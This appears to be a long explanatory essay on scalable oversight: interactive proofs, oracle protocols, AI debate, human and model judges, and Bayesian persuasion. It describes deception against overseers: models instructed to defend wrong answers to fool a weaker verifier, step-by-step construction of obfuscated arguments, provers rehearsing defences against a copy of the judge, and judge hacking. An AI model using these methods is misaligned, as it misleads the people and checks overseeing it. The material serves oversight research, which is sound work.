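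Fingerprints are especially useful with probabilistically checkable proofs, which let a verifier test a long proof by reading a few randomly chosen places. If an ordinary proof of 1,000 steps contains one false step, someone who checks ten steps at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it. A probabilistically checkable proof is written in a redundant code that spreads every error. For example, instead of stating the line 5X, the prover might list its value at all 101 points. If he lists any other line, at least 100 of the 101 entries will be wrong, so checking one at random will almost certainly reveal the error. The full construction also has to catch lists that follow no line at all. Every claim in NP has a proof of this kind, and the number of places the verifier must read doesn't grow with the length of the proof. The prover has to fix the whole proof before he learns which places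 the verifier will read.

### What the guarantee needs

A verifier can rely on these results only if she has four things:

1. an exact claim, which is definitely true or false and stays the same throughout
2. a final check that she can carry out herself
3. questions that the prover can't predict
4. the discipline to follow the protocol whatever the prover says.

Ordinary arguments often lack an exact claim. "This lease is fair to tenants" is open to interpretation in a way that "the sum is 5" is not, so a persuader who is struggling to defend it can quietly change what he meant. The tenant does better to ask something more exact, such as whether any clause lets the landlord raise the rent before June.

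The sum-check protocol reduces a claim about billions of values to a claim about one value, which the verifier computes herself. It is harder for a juror questioning an expert witness to reach a claim she can check herself, because each answer tends to rest on something else she has to take on his word, such as a laboratory result or the opinion of other experts. She can reach one only where there is a record she can read or a measurement she can repeat.

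Cross-examiners, tax auditors and oral examiners all ask unpredictable questions, though readers of a prospectus can't. But random questions protect the questioner only if a false claim would fail a good share of them. Two different lines differ at almost every point, but a liar's story can match the truth in every detail except one. If an employee submits 500 receipts and one is forged, an auditor who examines 25 at random has a 5 percent chance of finding it. If 100 are forged, her chance of finding at least one is above 99 percent.

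A person may also fail to follow the protocol. The verifier in sum-check only adds, compares and draws random numbers, and no message from the prover can make her skip a comparison. A human questioner can be tired, flattered or in a hurry, and a persuader may convince her that a mismatch was a typing error or that the last check isn't worth the trouble. Even when the protocol is sound, influence that involves no argument can still work on her.

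### Protocols that consult people

Some researchers have tried to extend the guarantee to claims that depend on human judgement. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long contract written by a language model, in which a lawyer would have to judge every passage. They treat the lawyer as an oracle, a source that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Shamir's theorem doesn't cover calculations that consult an oracle, because its proof rewrites the whole calculation as a formula, and nobody can write a formula for the lawyer's judgement.

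Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan showing that no protocol with a single prover can work for every such calculation. Roughly, if the result depends on all of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all, so the prover saves her no work. One response is a debate protocol, in which a second strong party argues the other side. Chen and colleagues avoid this because it assumes that the two parties are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They show instead that a single prover suffices under either of two conditions.

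One condition is that the result is robust, meaning that a small share of wrong answers would not change it. Suppose a verdict rests on 100,000 human judgements and would stay the same if up to 1 percent of them were wrong. The prover works out the verdict, records every question and answer, and sends a fingerprint of the record. He then gives a cryptographic argument that the verdict follows from the recorded answers. The verifier picks 200 entries at random and asks the human judge those questions. A false verdict would require more than 1 percent of the entries to be wrong, so the chance that all 200 would look right is less than 14 percent. With 460 entries, it falls below 1 percent. These numbers would be the same if the verdict rested on ten million judgements. A version of the protocol without cryptography is sound against any prover, but the verifier's work then grows with the total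 number of judgements.

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would mean little. They suggest creating it through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works less well for their own example. If five people read each clause of a 1,000-clause contract, they make 5,000 judgements, but changing three about a single clause is enough to reverse the verdict that every clause is sound. To rule that out by random sampling, the verifier would need more judgements than if one person read the whole contract. The method suits questions in which small errors hardly matter, such as whether most customer complaints received a fair answer, but not a tenant's worry about one hidden clause. Chen and colleagues leave open how far redundancy can make real tasks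 robust.

The other condition is that the oracle's answers follow a formula with no high powers. The verifier then needs to consult the oracle only once, at a random point, because two different formulas of this kind agree at very few points. Sum-check relies on the same fact. Chen and colleagues present this protocol only as a cryptographic argument. They suggest that it could apply to a large database, since any database can be extended to such a formula in a standard way. But the random point will almost never be an actual entry, so someone the verifier trusts has to calculate the formula's value there. A human judge couldn't help, because the point doesn't correspond to any question a person could understand.

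Chen and colleagues have not tested their protocols in practice. The protocols also require the verifier to have a full description of the calculation, even if it is too long for her to carry out. They do not show how she could check a task that nobody knows how to describe.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a protocol that works only when the prover is a computer program. The verifier saves the program's state, asks a question, and can later restore the saved state and ask something else. The restored program has no memory of its earlier answer, so it can't keep its story consistent with that answer as a human witness could. The protocol needs neither cryptography nor a truthful second prover. An honest prover's work grows only in proportion to the original calculation, and after some preparation the verifier's work depends mainly on the length of the input.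 However, the verifier must control the prover's machine, so a company can use the protocol on its own model, but a tenant talking to that company's chatbot cannot.

In such protocols, an ordinary program acts as the verifier and asks a person only for occasional judgements. Those judgements count as correct by definition, as Zhang and colleagues point out about Chen and colleagues' work. If the contract contains a passage written to mislead lawyers and the lawyer approves it by mistake, the protocol treats that approval as correct.

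### When the verifier makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues treat the verifier as a person who can make mistakes. Suppose a check done correctly passes a false claim with probability at most q, and she does it correctly with probability at least c. A false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). She multiplies these limits over successive checks and accepts the claim once the product falls to the risk she has chosen. Her chance of accepting a false claim stays within that risk against any prover, even one who adapts his answers as he goes, provided that q and c are right for everything he might say.

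In 1977, Rusins Freivalds published a test for matrix multiplication that has a known q. A prover claims that the table of numbers C is the product of the tables A and B. The verifier draws a random column t of zeros and ones, multiplies B by t and then A by the result, and compares this with C times t. Suppose C has a wrong entry. One digit of t multiplies that entry, and whatever the other digits are, at most one of its two possible values lets C pass, so a wrong table fails at least half the time.

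Zhang and colleagues compare doing five such checks with multiplying two 20-by-20 tables in full, given the same total effort available. Under their assumptions, a person accepts a wrong table at most 3.3 percent of the time after the five checks, against 6.2 percent after the full multiplication, because she is more likely to slip in the longer task. This result depends on guesses about mental strain. When they halve the strain they assume for the full multiplication, that method also meets their targets for both kinds of error.

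The conference organizer described earlier is in a worse position, because if one of 100 requirements is violated, a random check has only a 1 percent chance of finding it. She may want to follow up on answers that seem suspicious, but nobody knows how likely such questions are to expose a conflict, so they don't count towards the guarantee. If she uses four in five questions for follow-ups, she needs 1,663 passed checks instead of just over 300. Zhang and colleagues note that if she made no mistakes, she could settle the matter by checking all 100 requirements once.

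These calculations don't show how well free-form questioning works, where the questioner has no list of checks with known chances. *Trust but Verify*, by the same three researchers, measured this with language models in both roles. One model chose an answer to a multiple-choice question and supported it with three to five separate claims. The other could accept, reject, or challenge the weakest claim, for up to twelve turns. The researchers state that the formal guarantees don't carry over, because both models make mistakes and nothing limits how often.

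On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this questioning separated better answers from worse ones. When the smaller GPT-5.4-mini questioned GPT-5.4, it accepted 43 percent of the answers without revision, and 98 percent of those were right, compared with 63 percent of the rest. The questioning worked particularly well in chemistry. *Trust but Verify* suggests that a questioner who doesn't know the subject can still spot a step that doesn't follow, but that a false belief stated with confidence is harder to catch. But on the harder Humanity's Last Exam, as described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 could not tell Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers from its wrong ones.

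Asking Sonnet each question eight times and keeping only the unanimous answers is much simpler than having Haiku question it, and did about as well on GPQA Diamond. Sonnet gave the same answer every time on 72 percent of the questions, and 91.5 percent of those answers were right. Haiku's questioning, in a version that required at least one challenge, picked out 65 percent of the answers, of which 90 percent were right. With an honest but fallible prover, questioning may therefore have little advantage over repeating the question. Repetition doesn't protect against a deceptive prover, who can give the same false answer every time.

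*Trust but Verify* assumes a prover that defends its real best answer. Zhang and colleagues later dropped that assumption in two experiments on GPQA Diamond. They gave Sonnet the correct answer to each of the 198 questions and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku questioned Sonnet as before, without knowing about the instruction. In the first experiment, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1 percent). In the second, they also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence and that the verifier was a smaller model. Haiku then accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs (9.1 percent), but the increase could easily be due to chance.

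Haiku accepted 15 percent of Sonnet's honest mistakes on the same questions, which is higher than these rates. This is probably because Sonnet makes honest mistakes mostly on hard questions, where Haiku is also weak, whereas in the experiments it had to lie on every question, including easy ones. A deceiver that could choose when to lie would lie on the hard questions.

Zhang and colleagues warn that two deceptive strategies don't represent every prover that adapts to its questioner, so the results set no upper limit on how often Haiku could be fooled. For example, a prover with its own copy of Haiku could privately test thousands of defences and use the one that worked best. Neither study used people as verifiers, so nobody yet knows how reliably people would carry out the checks the theory requires.

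## Does a second strong party arguing the other side protect the judge?

Random questions are little help to a tenant worried about one bad clause in a long lease. An expert who reads the whole lease and gains by finding the clause would help her more. He only has to point to it, and she can read it herself. Debate uses the same idea. Two capable parties argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and each wins by exposing flaws in the other's argument.

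### Following one line of argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work people cannot judge directly. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system said the most true and useful things. One system's win is the other's loss, but neither has to defend a falsehood, because both may give the same answer.

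In one of their examples, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows a single line of claims and objections, rather than a full comparison of the two places, until one debater has no reply left that would change her mind.

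A judge can catch a false claim by checking a single line, even when the full argument is enormous. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six, and Bob argues the other side. The rules require her to say how many are in each half of the range. She says four from 1 to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, where there are only two. Bob points to the upper half. She then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and he points to the second group, which contains only 13. She splits that group into one prime in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16, and he points to the last pair. Now she has to say that 15 or 16 is prime, and the judge can see that neither is.

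Doubling the range adds only one round, so Bob could expose a false count of the primes up to a billion billion in about sixty rounds. The judge would add two numbers in each round and test one number at the end.

Irving and colleagues show that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE by judging their debate. Shamir's theorem shows that interactive proofs can settle the same questions, but it doesn't cover calculations that depend on human judgement. A debate can include that judgement, since its last step can be a question for a person.

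However, the judge's protection comes from Bob rather than from unpredictable questions. If Bob is lazy, outmatched or secretly on Alice's side, the judge is no better protected than if she faced Alice alone.

### Is it harder to lie than to expose a lie?

The proposal rests on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether this is true in a given setting. Bob must be able to find the false step, and the judge must be able to settle the small question he narrows the dispute to. A debate can't help her decide whether a coin landed heads if she never sees the coin. She also has to give up a belief when the argument goes against it, which people often fail to do. And if Bob shows that one of Alice's points was misleading, the judge has to rule against Alice even if another was moving.

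The first experiment avoided these human weaknesses by using a program as the judge. Two debating programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and the judge saw only a few of its pixels. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them. When the judge saw six random bright pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. In the debates, an honest and a dishonest debater each committed to a digit, then took turns revealing six pixels in total. The judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9 percent of the pictures, with the dishonest one using whichever wrong digit worked best.

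Without the commitment, the honest debater's rate fell to 74.4 percent. A dishonest debater that can change its claim during the game is much harder to catch. But even then it could not invent evidence, and the game's six moves left no room for a long argument.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates on physics questions in which people played all the roles. Some dishonest tactics had remedies. One such tactic was to use a vague term early on and decide later what it had meant. The remedy for AI debaters, which resembles the rewinding protocol, is to let the opponent later question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement.

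They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which have so many steps that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can find the flaw with reasonable effort. Alice can build one as follows.

1. She takes the false answer she has to defend.
2. She looks for a supporting claim that would probably be true if her answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong.
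3. She makes sure that the claim would help her case if the judge assumed it, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
4. She argues that the claim is true and that her answer follows from it.
5. She supports that claim in the same way, and repeats this many times.

Alice doesn't need to know which of her claims are false. After enough repetitions she has probably collected several false claims that sound reasonable, and she can reach a false answer from them without making any other mistake.

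A simplified version of their example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a large number X and argues that no prime up to X divides RSA-2048, and that no prime between X and the square root of RSA-2048 does either. If both statements were true, the number would be prime. Bob, who argues the other side, knows that one of them is false, but he can't say which without knowing roughly how big the smallest factor is. If Alice divides the range into thousands of intervals, almost every interval the judge could ask about contains no factor.

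Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because Bob could explain that testing whether a number is prime is far easier than factoring it. No similar explanation would have exposed their physics arguments. They report that they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, though they give examples rather than a success rate.

Checking steps at random won't help the judge much either. If one step in 10,000 is flawed, 100 random checks will find it only 1 percent of the time. Bob may be certain that the conclusion is false but able to say only that each step has about a one in 10,000 chance of being the flawed one. A dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument of the same length.

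The judge needs a rule for these cases, and both obvious rules fail. If she accepts every argument in which Bob can't locate a flaw, she will accept false claims backed by obfuscated arguments, so she loses soundness. If she rejects an argument whenever Bob insists it has a flaw somewhere, he can make her reject any long argument for a true claim, so she loses completeness.

The judge can't simply distrust long arguments either, because honest ones are often long too. In one honest physics argument from Barnes and Christiano, about thirty claims covered less than half of the argument. The debaters disagreed most over a claim that one side considered nearly 100 percent likely and the other 96 percent. The judge would often have had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater on it.

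An honest expert's experience may not help her find the flaw in the liar's argument. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems can be rightly confident of an answer because a certain approach has always worked. She can know from that experience that the liar's conclusion is wrong without knowing which of his 10,000 small steps is wrong, because she never reasoned in those steps.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a search would turn up any flaw in it. This could be because the argument is small enough to search completely, or because its conclusion is robust in Chen and colleagues' sense, meaning that only many wrong steps would overturn it. When debaters have realistic computing power, debate can settle only problems in the complexity class MA, which is roughly NP with a verifier who may toss coins, and not all of PSPACE.

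### Writing out every step

Computer scientists have since designed debates that limit obfuscation, though each puts some burden on honest debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires Alice to write out her full reasoning in steps that careful people could check. Bob then names a wrong step, and the judge looks only at that step. Alice can no longer split an easy question into hard ones during the debate, because she has already written out all her steps.

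The honest side wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power. If the reasoning takes T steps and needs little memory, the honest debater's work grows only in proportion to T log T, and the number of questions for human judges stays constant. This suits documents such as contracts, where Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A debater can read every clause of the tenant's lease, and the tenant needs to look only at the clause the debater objects to.

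But someone has to be able to write the full argument. For a large piece of software, the programmer would have to explain how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. An expert whose confidence comes from experience may have no such argument.

The fixed number of human judgements can also be very large when people's answers vary. Alice then states how likely people are to answer yes at each step, and the judge settles a dispute by collecting many independent answers to the same question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out this protocol with its constants. If a shift of one percentage point in people's answers moves the final result by at most one point, the formula gives about twenty million answers to settle one dispute. That number is the same for an argument of a thousand steps or a billion, as the theorem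 guarantees, but nobody could collect that many answers. The paper also shows that a debater who wins honestly within the rules can still choose among winning arguments to serve some other aim.

### Making the prover find the error

Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, keeps the short line of argument but changes who has to find the flaw. In the current version (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*), Alice splits her claim into parts and Bob estimates the probability of each part. Alice must then pick one part and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that part.

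If Alice has built an obfuscated argument, she doesn't know where the flaw is any better than Bob does. She therefore can't reliably pick out which of Bob's probabilities is wrong, and Bob wins when neither side can find an error. He only has to give probabilities that Alice can't improve on, so he no longer has to search 10,000 steps for one mistake. By the theorem, he can give such probabilities with not much more computation than she uses.

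This puts honest provers at a disadvantage. Suppose Alice's conclusion is true but depends on 100 parts all being true, and Bob gives each part a probability of 99 percent. If the parts are independent, his figures make the conclusion only 37 percent likely. Each figure is off by one percentage point, an error too small for Alice to demonstrate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that Alice can find a stable way to split her claim, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly affect whether the claim is true. They argue that people should be suspicious anyway of an argument that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements. In their example of a stable argument, a programmer supplies so many software tests that doubts about any single test don't matter.

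The stability condition is needed only for completeness. If an honest Alice has no stable argument, she loses and the judge misses a truth. A dishonest Alice loses on average over a range of questions, whether or not her argument is stable, but the guarantee doesn't cover every case. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three of the paper's six authors found and corrected the error.

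### Rejecting claims that are too sensitive

In October 2026, two of those three authors led work on a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain it with a claim about published research. Suppose the judge will believe Alice if most of the correct papers on a question support her, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If fewer than half actually do, she must have misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts as support. Bob picks a paper at random from those she counts as support, and has at least a one in four chance of finding a false description. If he does this twelve times, the chance that he finds none is at most about 3 percent.

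Suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her. One misdescribed paper would overturn that majority, so Bob might have to check all 50. Under the rules, he can instead show that her claim is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

Bob can find a lie without knowing where it is, as long as he knows how to sample for it. This also works when each part has parts of its own, though his chances shrink with every level. With five levels like the one above, each attempt has a one in 1,024 chance of reaching a lie, so about 3,000 attempts give him a 95 percent chance of finding one. With 99 parts at each level, searching everything would mean checking 9.5 billion claims.

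This protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but works for every question, not just on average. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as an oracle, using no knowledge of how people judge.

Like random sampling, these rules don't suit the tenant's worry about a single clause. They would protect her from a false assurance that the lease is safe, but an honest adviser couldn't use them to show her that a safe lease is safe. For that, she needs an opponent who can read every clause, as in doubly-efficient debate.

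### Debates before human judges

These theorems don't show how people respond to real debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the mixed results of early experiments. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters see a text hidden from the judge. Debate then worked better than consultancy, in which one capable party argues for one answer and the judge may question that party. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues showed that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that, without a hidden text, debate was not consistently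 better than letting the judge answer alone.

Letting debaters read a text that the judge can't see is a poor way to simulate superior intelligence. A debater who quotes from the text gives the judge a fact she lacked, but she may need no help with the reasoning.

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements instead of using a hidden text. Each pair had one true statement and one false one, and the pairs covered ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. In one pair, one statement said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other said that it had funded exploratory research and then judged such flights unviable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words, without knowing what the judge believed. In the consultancy condition, a single copy defended one statement, and that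 statement was false in half of the prepared sessions.

The human part of the study collected 507 judgements from English speakers recruited online, spread over five conditions. Each person judged one case, choosing between two statements before and after, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people began with a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

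| Condition | Right at first | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after group discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two language models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The main result is a statistically significant rise in accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. The rise looks less impressive because accuracy started below chance. If the debate had merely made everybody doubt their beliefs and guess, accuracy would still have risen to 50 percent. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right at first and 53 afterwards. If 92 people guessed by tossing coins, 53 or more would be right about one time in eleven.

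The other debate conditions began near 50 percent, and none of their gains was statistically significant on its own. Averaged over all four, accuracy rose from about 49 to about 58 percent. This average is better evidence than the headline figure that debate helps, but it suggests a smaller benefit.

The consultancy result is consistent with people being as likely to believe a false consultant as a true one. Carro and colleagues report that consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. However, consultancy ended only nine points below debate, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

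In the pooled data from debate and human discussion, judgements made with confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all judgements, but only 28 percent of judgements were that confident. Combining people's answers also helped. When the researchers regrouped the individual answers and took a vote within each group, giving confident members more weight, the groups were right 45.8 percent of the time before the debates and 65.3 percent after them. Discussion added nothing to what people had already learned from the debate.

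These debates tested only a mild form of deception. The liar had about 300 words, far too few for an argument of thousands of steps, and could not choose the falsehood that would be easiest to defend. No outside expert checked the statements, and some are debatable. One "true" belief is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

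### Debates before weaker models

In the same study, language models also judged the debates, making more than 75,000 judgements. The table shows how they did when the researchers gave them no starting beliefs.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
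| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small model, were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4 to 76.6 percent.

Most of the models were right far more often than people, both before and after the debate, so these results don't show that people are better judges. Many of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so a debate could do little to improve their accuracy and could reduce it. Gemma-3-4B is the more worrying case for a weak judge, because it was right almost three times in four before the debate and did no better than guessing after hearing both sides.

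The researchers also told some models to start from a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to 20 percent. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to hold the belief and to revise it if they heard good reasons. A model that kept its error may just have been following the first instruction.

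Debate may work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not much weaker. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or when judge and debaters were the same model. Carro and colleagues think their results for model judges fit this pattern, though they did not vary the gap directly. The results for human judges fit it less well, if people are further below Claude Opus 4.5 in ability than the model judges are. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied the gap in several games between unequal players, including debate. They found that the weaker side's chance of successful oversight falls as the gap widens.

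### Training debaters against a judge who makes mistakes

In most of these experiments, the debaters were ordinary models told to argue a side. The original proposal was to train debaters by rewarding whichever one wins, but this also rewards them for finding the judge's weaknesses. Researchers call this judge hacking. Wen and colleagues studied the same danger in models trained on human approval, but in debate an opponent is also trying to stop it.

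So far, a strong opponent seems to help the judge without fully protecting it. In one of several 2026 studies described by Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The answers became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, Kenton and colleagues reported the first evidence that debate training leads to less gaming of the reward than a standard method in which a model rates the answers. In a third, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

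A judge's errors can also do more damage in this kind of training than in ordinary learning. A program that learns from labelled examples can usually tolerate some wrong labels, making about one extra mistake for each over a long run. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove that learning from debate verdicts can be much more fragile. In some of their cases, a learner needs to make only ten mistakes if the judge is perfect, but each wrong verdict adds further mistakes in proportion to that ten. The learner sees only who won, not the right answers, so it has little information for correcting its errors. They also construct cases in which debaters who oppose each other can't learn the right answers at all, while debaters who cooperate can learn them after a few mistakes.

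A judge's systematic errors are worse than random ones, because a debater can learn to provoke them. Copies of the same judge share its blind spots, so a debater who learns to fool one can fool them all. Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a varied jury might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues tested this with panels of models that discussed each debate. In panels of seven copies of the same model, outnumbered members who were right gave up the correct answer 16.5 percent of the time, while outnumbered members who were wrong switched to it 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent.

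## Can an argument mislead without containing a false step?

Questioning and debate, like checking alone, mostly help someone find a false step, so they help much less against a persuader who makes no false steps. Suppose a man watches 100 tosses of a coin, and 50 come up heads. He tells a friend about 20 of the tosses that came up heads, giving the number of each. She can check those 20 on a video and confirm that he told the truth.

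Whether he misleads her depends on how she interprets his choice. Suppose she knows that the coin is one of two kinds and considers them equally likely. One kind lands heads two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. A head is twice as likely from the first kind, so each head doubles the odds that the coin is of that kind. If she treats the twenty tosses as a random sample, she will put the odds that the coin favours heads at about a million to one. The full record favours neither kind, because the 50 tails cancel the 50 heads.

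A more careful listener asks how he picked those tosses. If he was looking for twenty heads to report, he would have found them among 100 tosses more than 99 percent of the time with either kind of coin, so his report should barely change her belief about which coin he tossed. But if he reported every head he saw, the other eighty tosses were tails, and the same report is overwhelming evidence that the coin favours tails.

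The two kinds of coin come from Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). He argues that a listener should consider the rule a speaker used to choose what to say, as well as what he said. His other example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens another door to reveal an empty room. If he always opens an empty door, she should switch to the remaining one, which wins two times in three. If he opens a door only when her first choice was right, she should stay, even though she sees the same empty room.

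### Listening to someone paid to argue

Yudkowsky also describes a "clever arguer", whom the owner of one of two boxes hires to sell it by arguing that it contains a diamond. The law forbids him to lie, but he can leave things out. *The Bottom Line*, a companion essay, contrasts him with a curious inquirer who examines the boxes before writing down a conclusion. Different signs on the boxes would have led the inquirer to a different conclusion. The arguer's conclusion depends only on who paid him, so it is not evidence about the diamond, although the signs he points to are still evidence.

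In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's belief should rise with every point the arguer makes and drop sharply when he finishes, because until then he might have had more to say. Suppose the arguer has seen ten tosses of the coin and reports every head, one at a time, and the listener knows this. She starts at 50 percent that the coin favours heads, and after four heads she should be at 69 percent. If he then stops, she can infer that the other six tosses were tails, and she should fall to 20 percent. A listener who counted only the reported heads would be at 94 percent.

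A weak argument can count against the side that offers it. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes this point with a statistical model that treats each argument as a data point. When the model allows for the possibility that someone withheld data, a data point below the current estimate can raise the estimate.

However, the listener can make this correction only if she knows what the arguer wants. One commenter objected that she can read a clever arguer only if he is less clever than she is, or at least doesn't know how clever she is. If the owner of box B has secretly paid him, he can argue badly for box A and let her draw the wrong conclusion from his failure. The commenter later conceded that the listener can still learn from him if she knows who is paying him, or if the evidence he presents is overwhelming.

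### A prosecutor who hides nothing

Knowing the speaker's motives and methods doesn't fully protect the listener either. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a judge and a prosecutor who agree that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor only wants convictions. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report all the results honestly. The judge knows what he chose and why.

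The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict 30 percent of defendants if an investigation always revealed the truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it would flag all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent.

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Verdict |
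|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 | Convicted |
| Cleared | 0 | 40 | Acquitted |

The judge convicts 60 people although she knows that only 30 are guilty. She makes no error in reasoning, since half of the flagged people are guilty. Her verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. By her own measure, the investigation left her no better or worse off, but it sent 30 innocent people to prison. A fully revealing investigation would have made her right every time.

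Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, puts only one limit on the prosecutor. The judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to her belief before it. Here she ends up at 50 percent in 60 cases and at zero in the other 40, which averages to 30 percent. Any test that could raise her suspicion must also be able to lower it. If she starts at 30 percent, nobody can bring her to 50 percent more than 60 percent of the time, or to 90 percent more than a third of the time. This holds even if the prosecutor runs one test after another and stops as soon as she is convinced, provided she knows his plan and sees every result. So even an ideal persuader can't make a listener like this believe whatever he wants.

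The limit also means that a judge with higher standards gets better evidence. If she convicted only when she was at least 90 percent sure of guilt, the prosecutor's best investigation would flag fewer than 5 percent of innocent defendants, instead of 43 percent. Robertson extends the example to a judge who especially dislikes convicting the innocent, and finds that persuasion becomes less effective. That result depends on the prosecutor knowing exactly how strong her dislike is. If he designs his investigation for a judge who convicts at 50 percent and she actually requires 51, he gets no convictions.

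The averaging rule protects only a listener who knows how the evidence came about. Kamenica (2019) includes this condition in the definition of the subject, which covers decision makers "who understand how information is generated". The friend who mistook twenty chosen heads for a random sample was unprotected because she would have become nearly certain of heads with either coin. She also had only two kinds of coin to consider. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on LessWrong, an economist asked whether the model could describe persuasive AI. A commenter replied that in most real cases, listing the possible states of the world would be practically impossible.

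### What silence gives away

Unlike this prosecutor, most speakers can keep unfavourable facts to themselves. Two papers from 1981 show that a sceptical listener can sometimes learn those facts anyway. In the simplest example in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981), a seller offers a box that could hold from 0 to 100 apples. He knows how many it holds, and he can't lie because the buyer can count them later. If he says there are at least six, she should conclude there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, she should conclude the box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he might as well tell her the number.

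Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming the worst about anything the salesman withholds. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters to her decision. Neither this result nor Grossman's relies on competition or reputation. Grossman chose a seller with no rivals and no repeat customers, who has the most to gain from misleading people.

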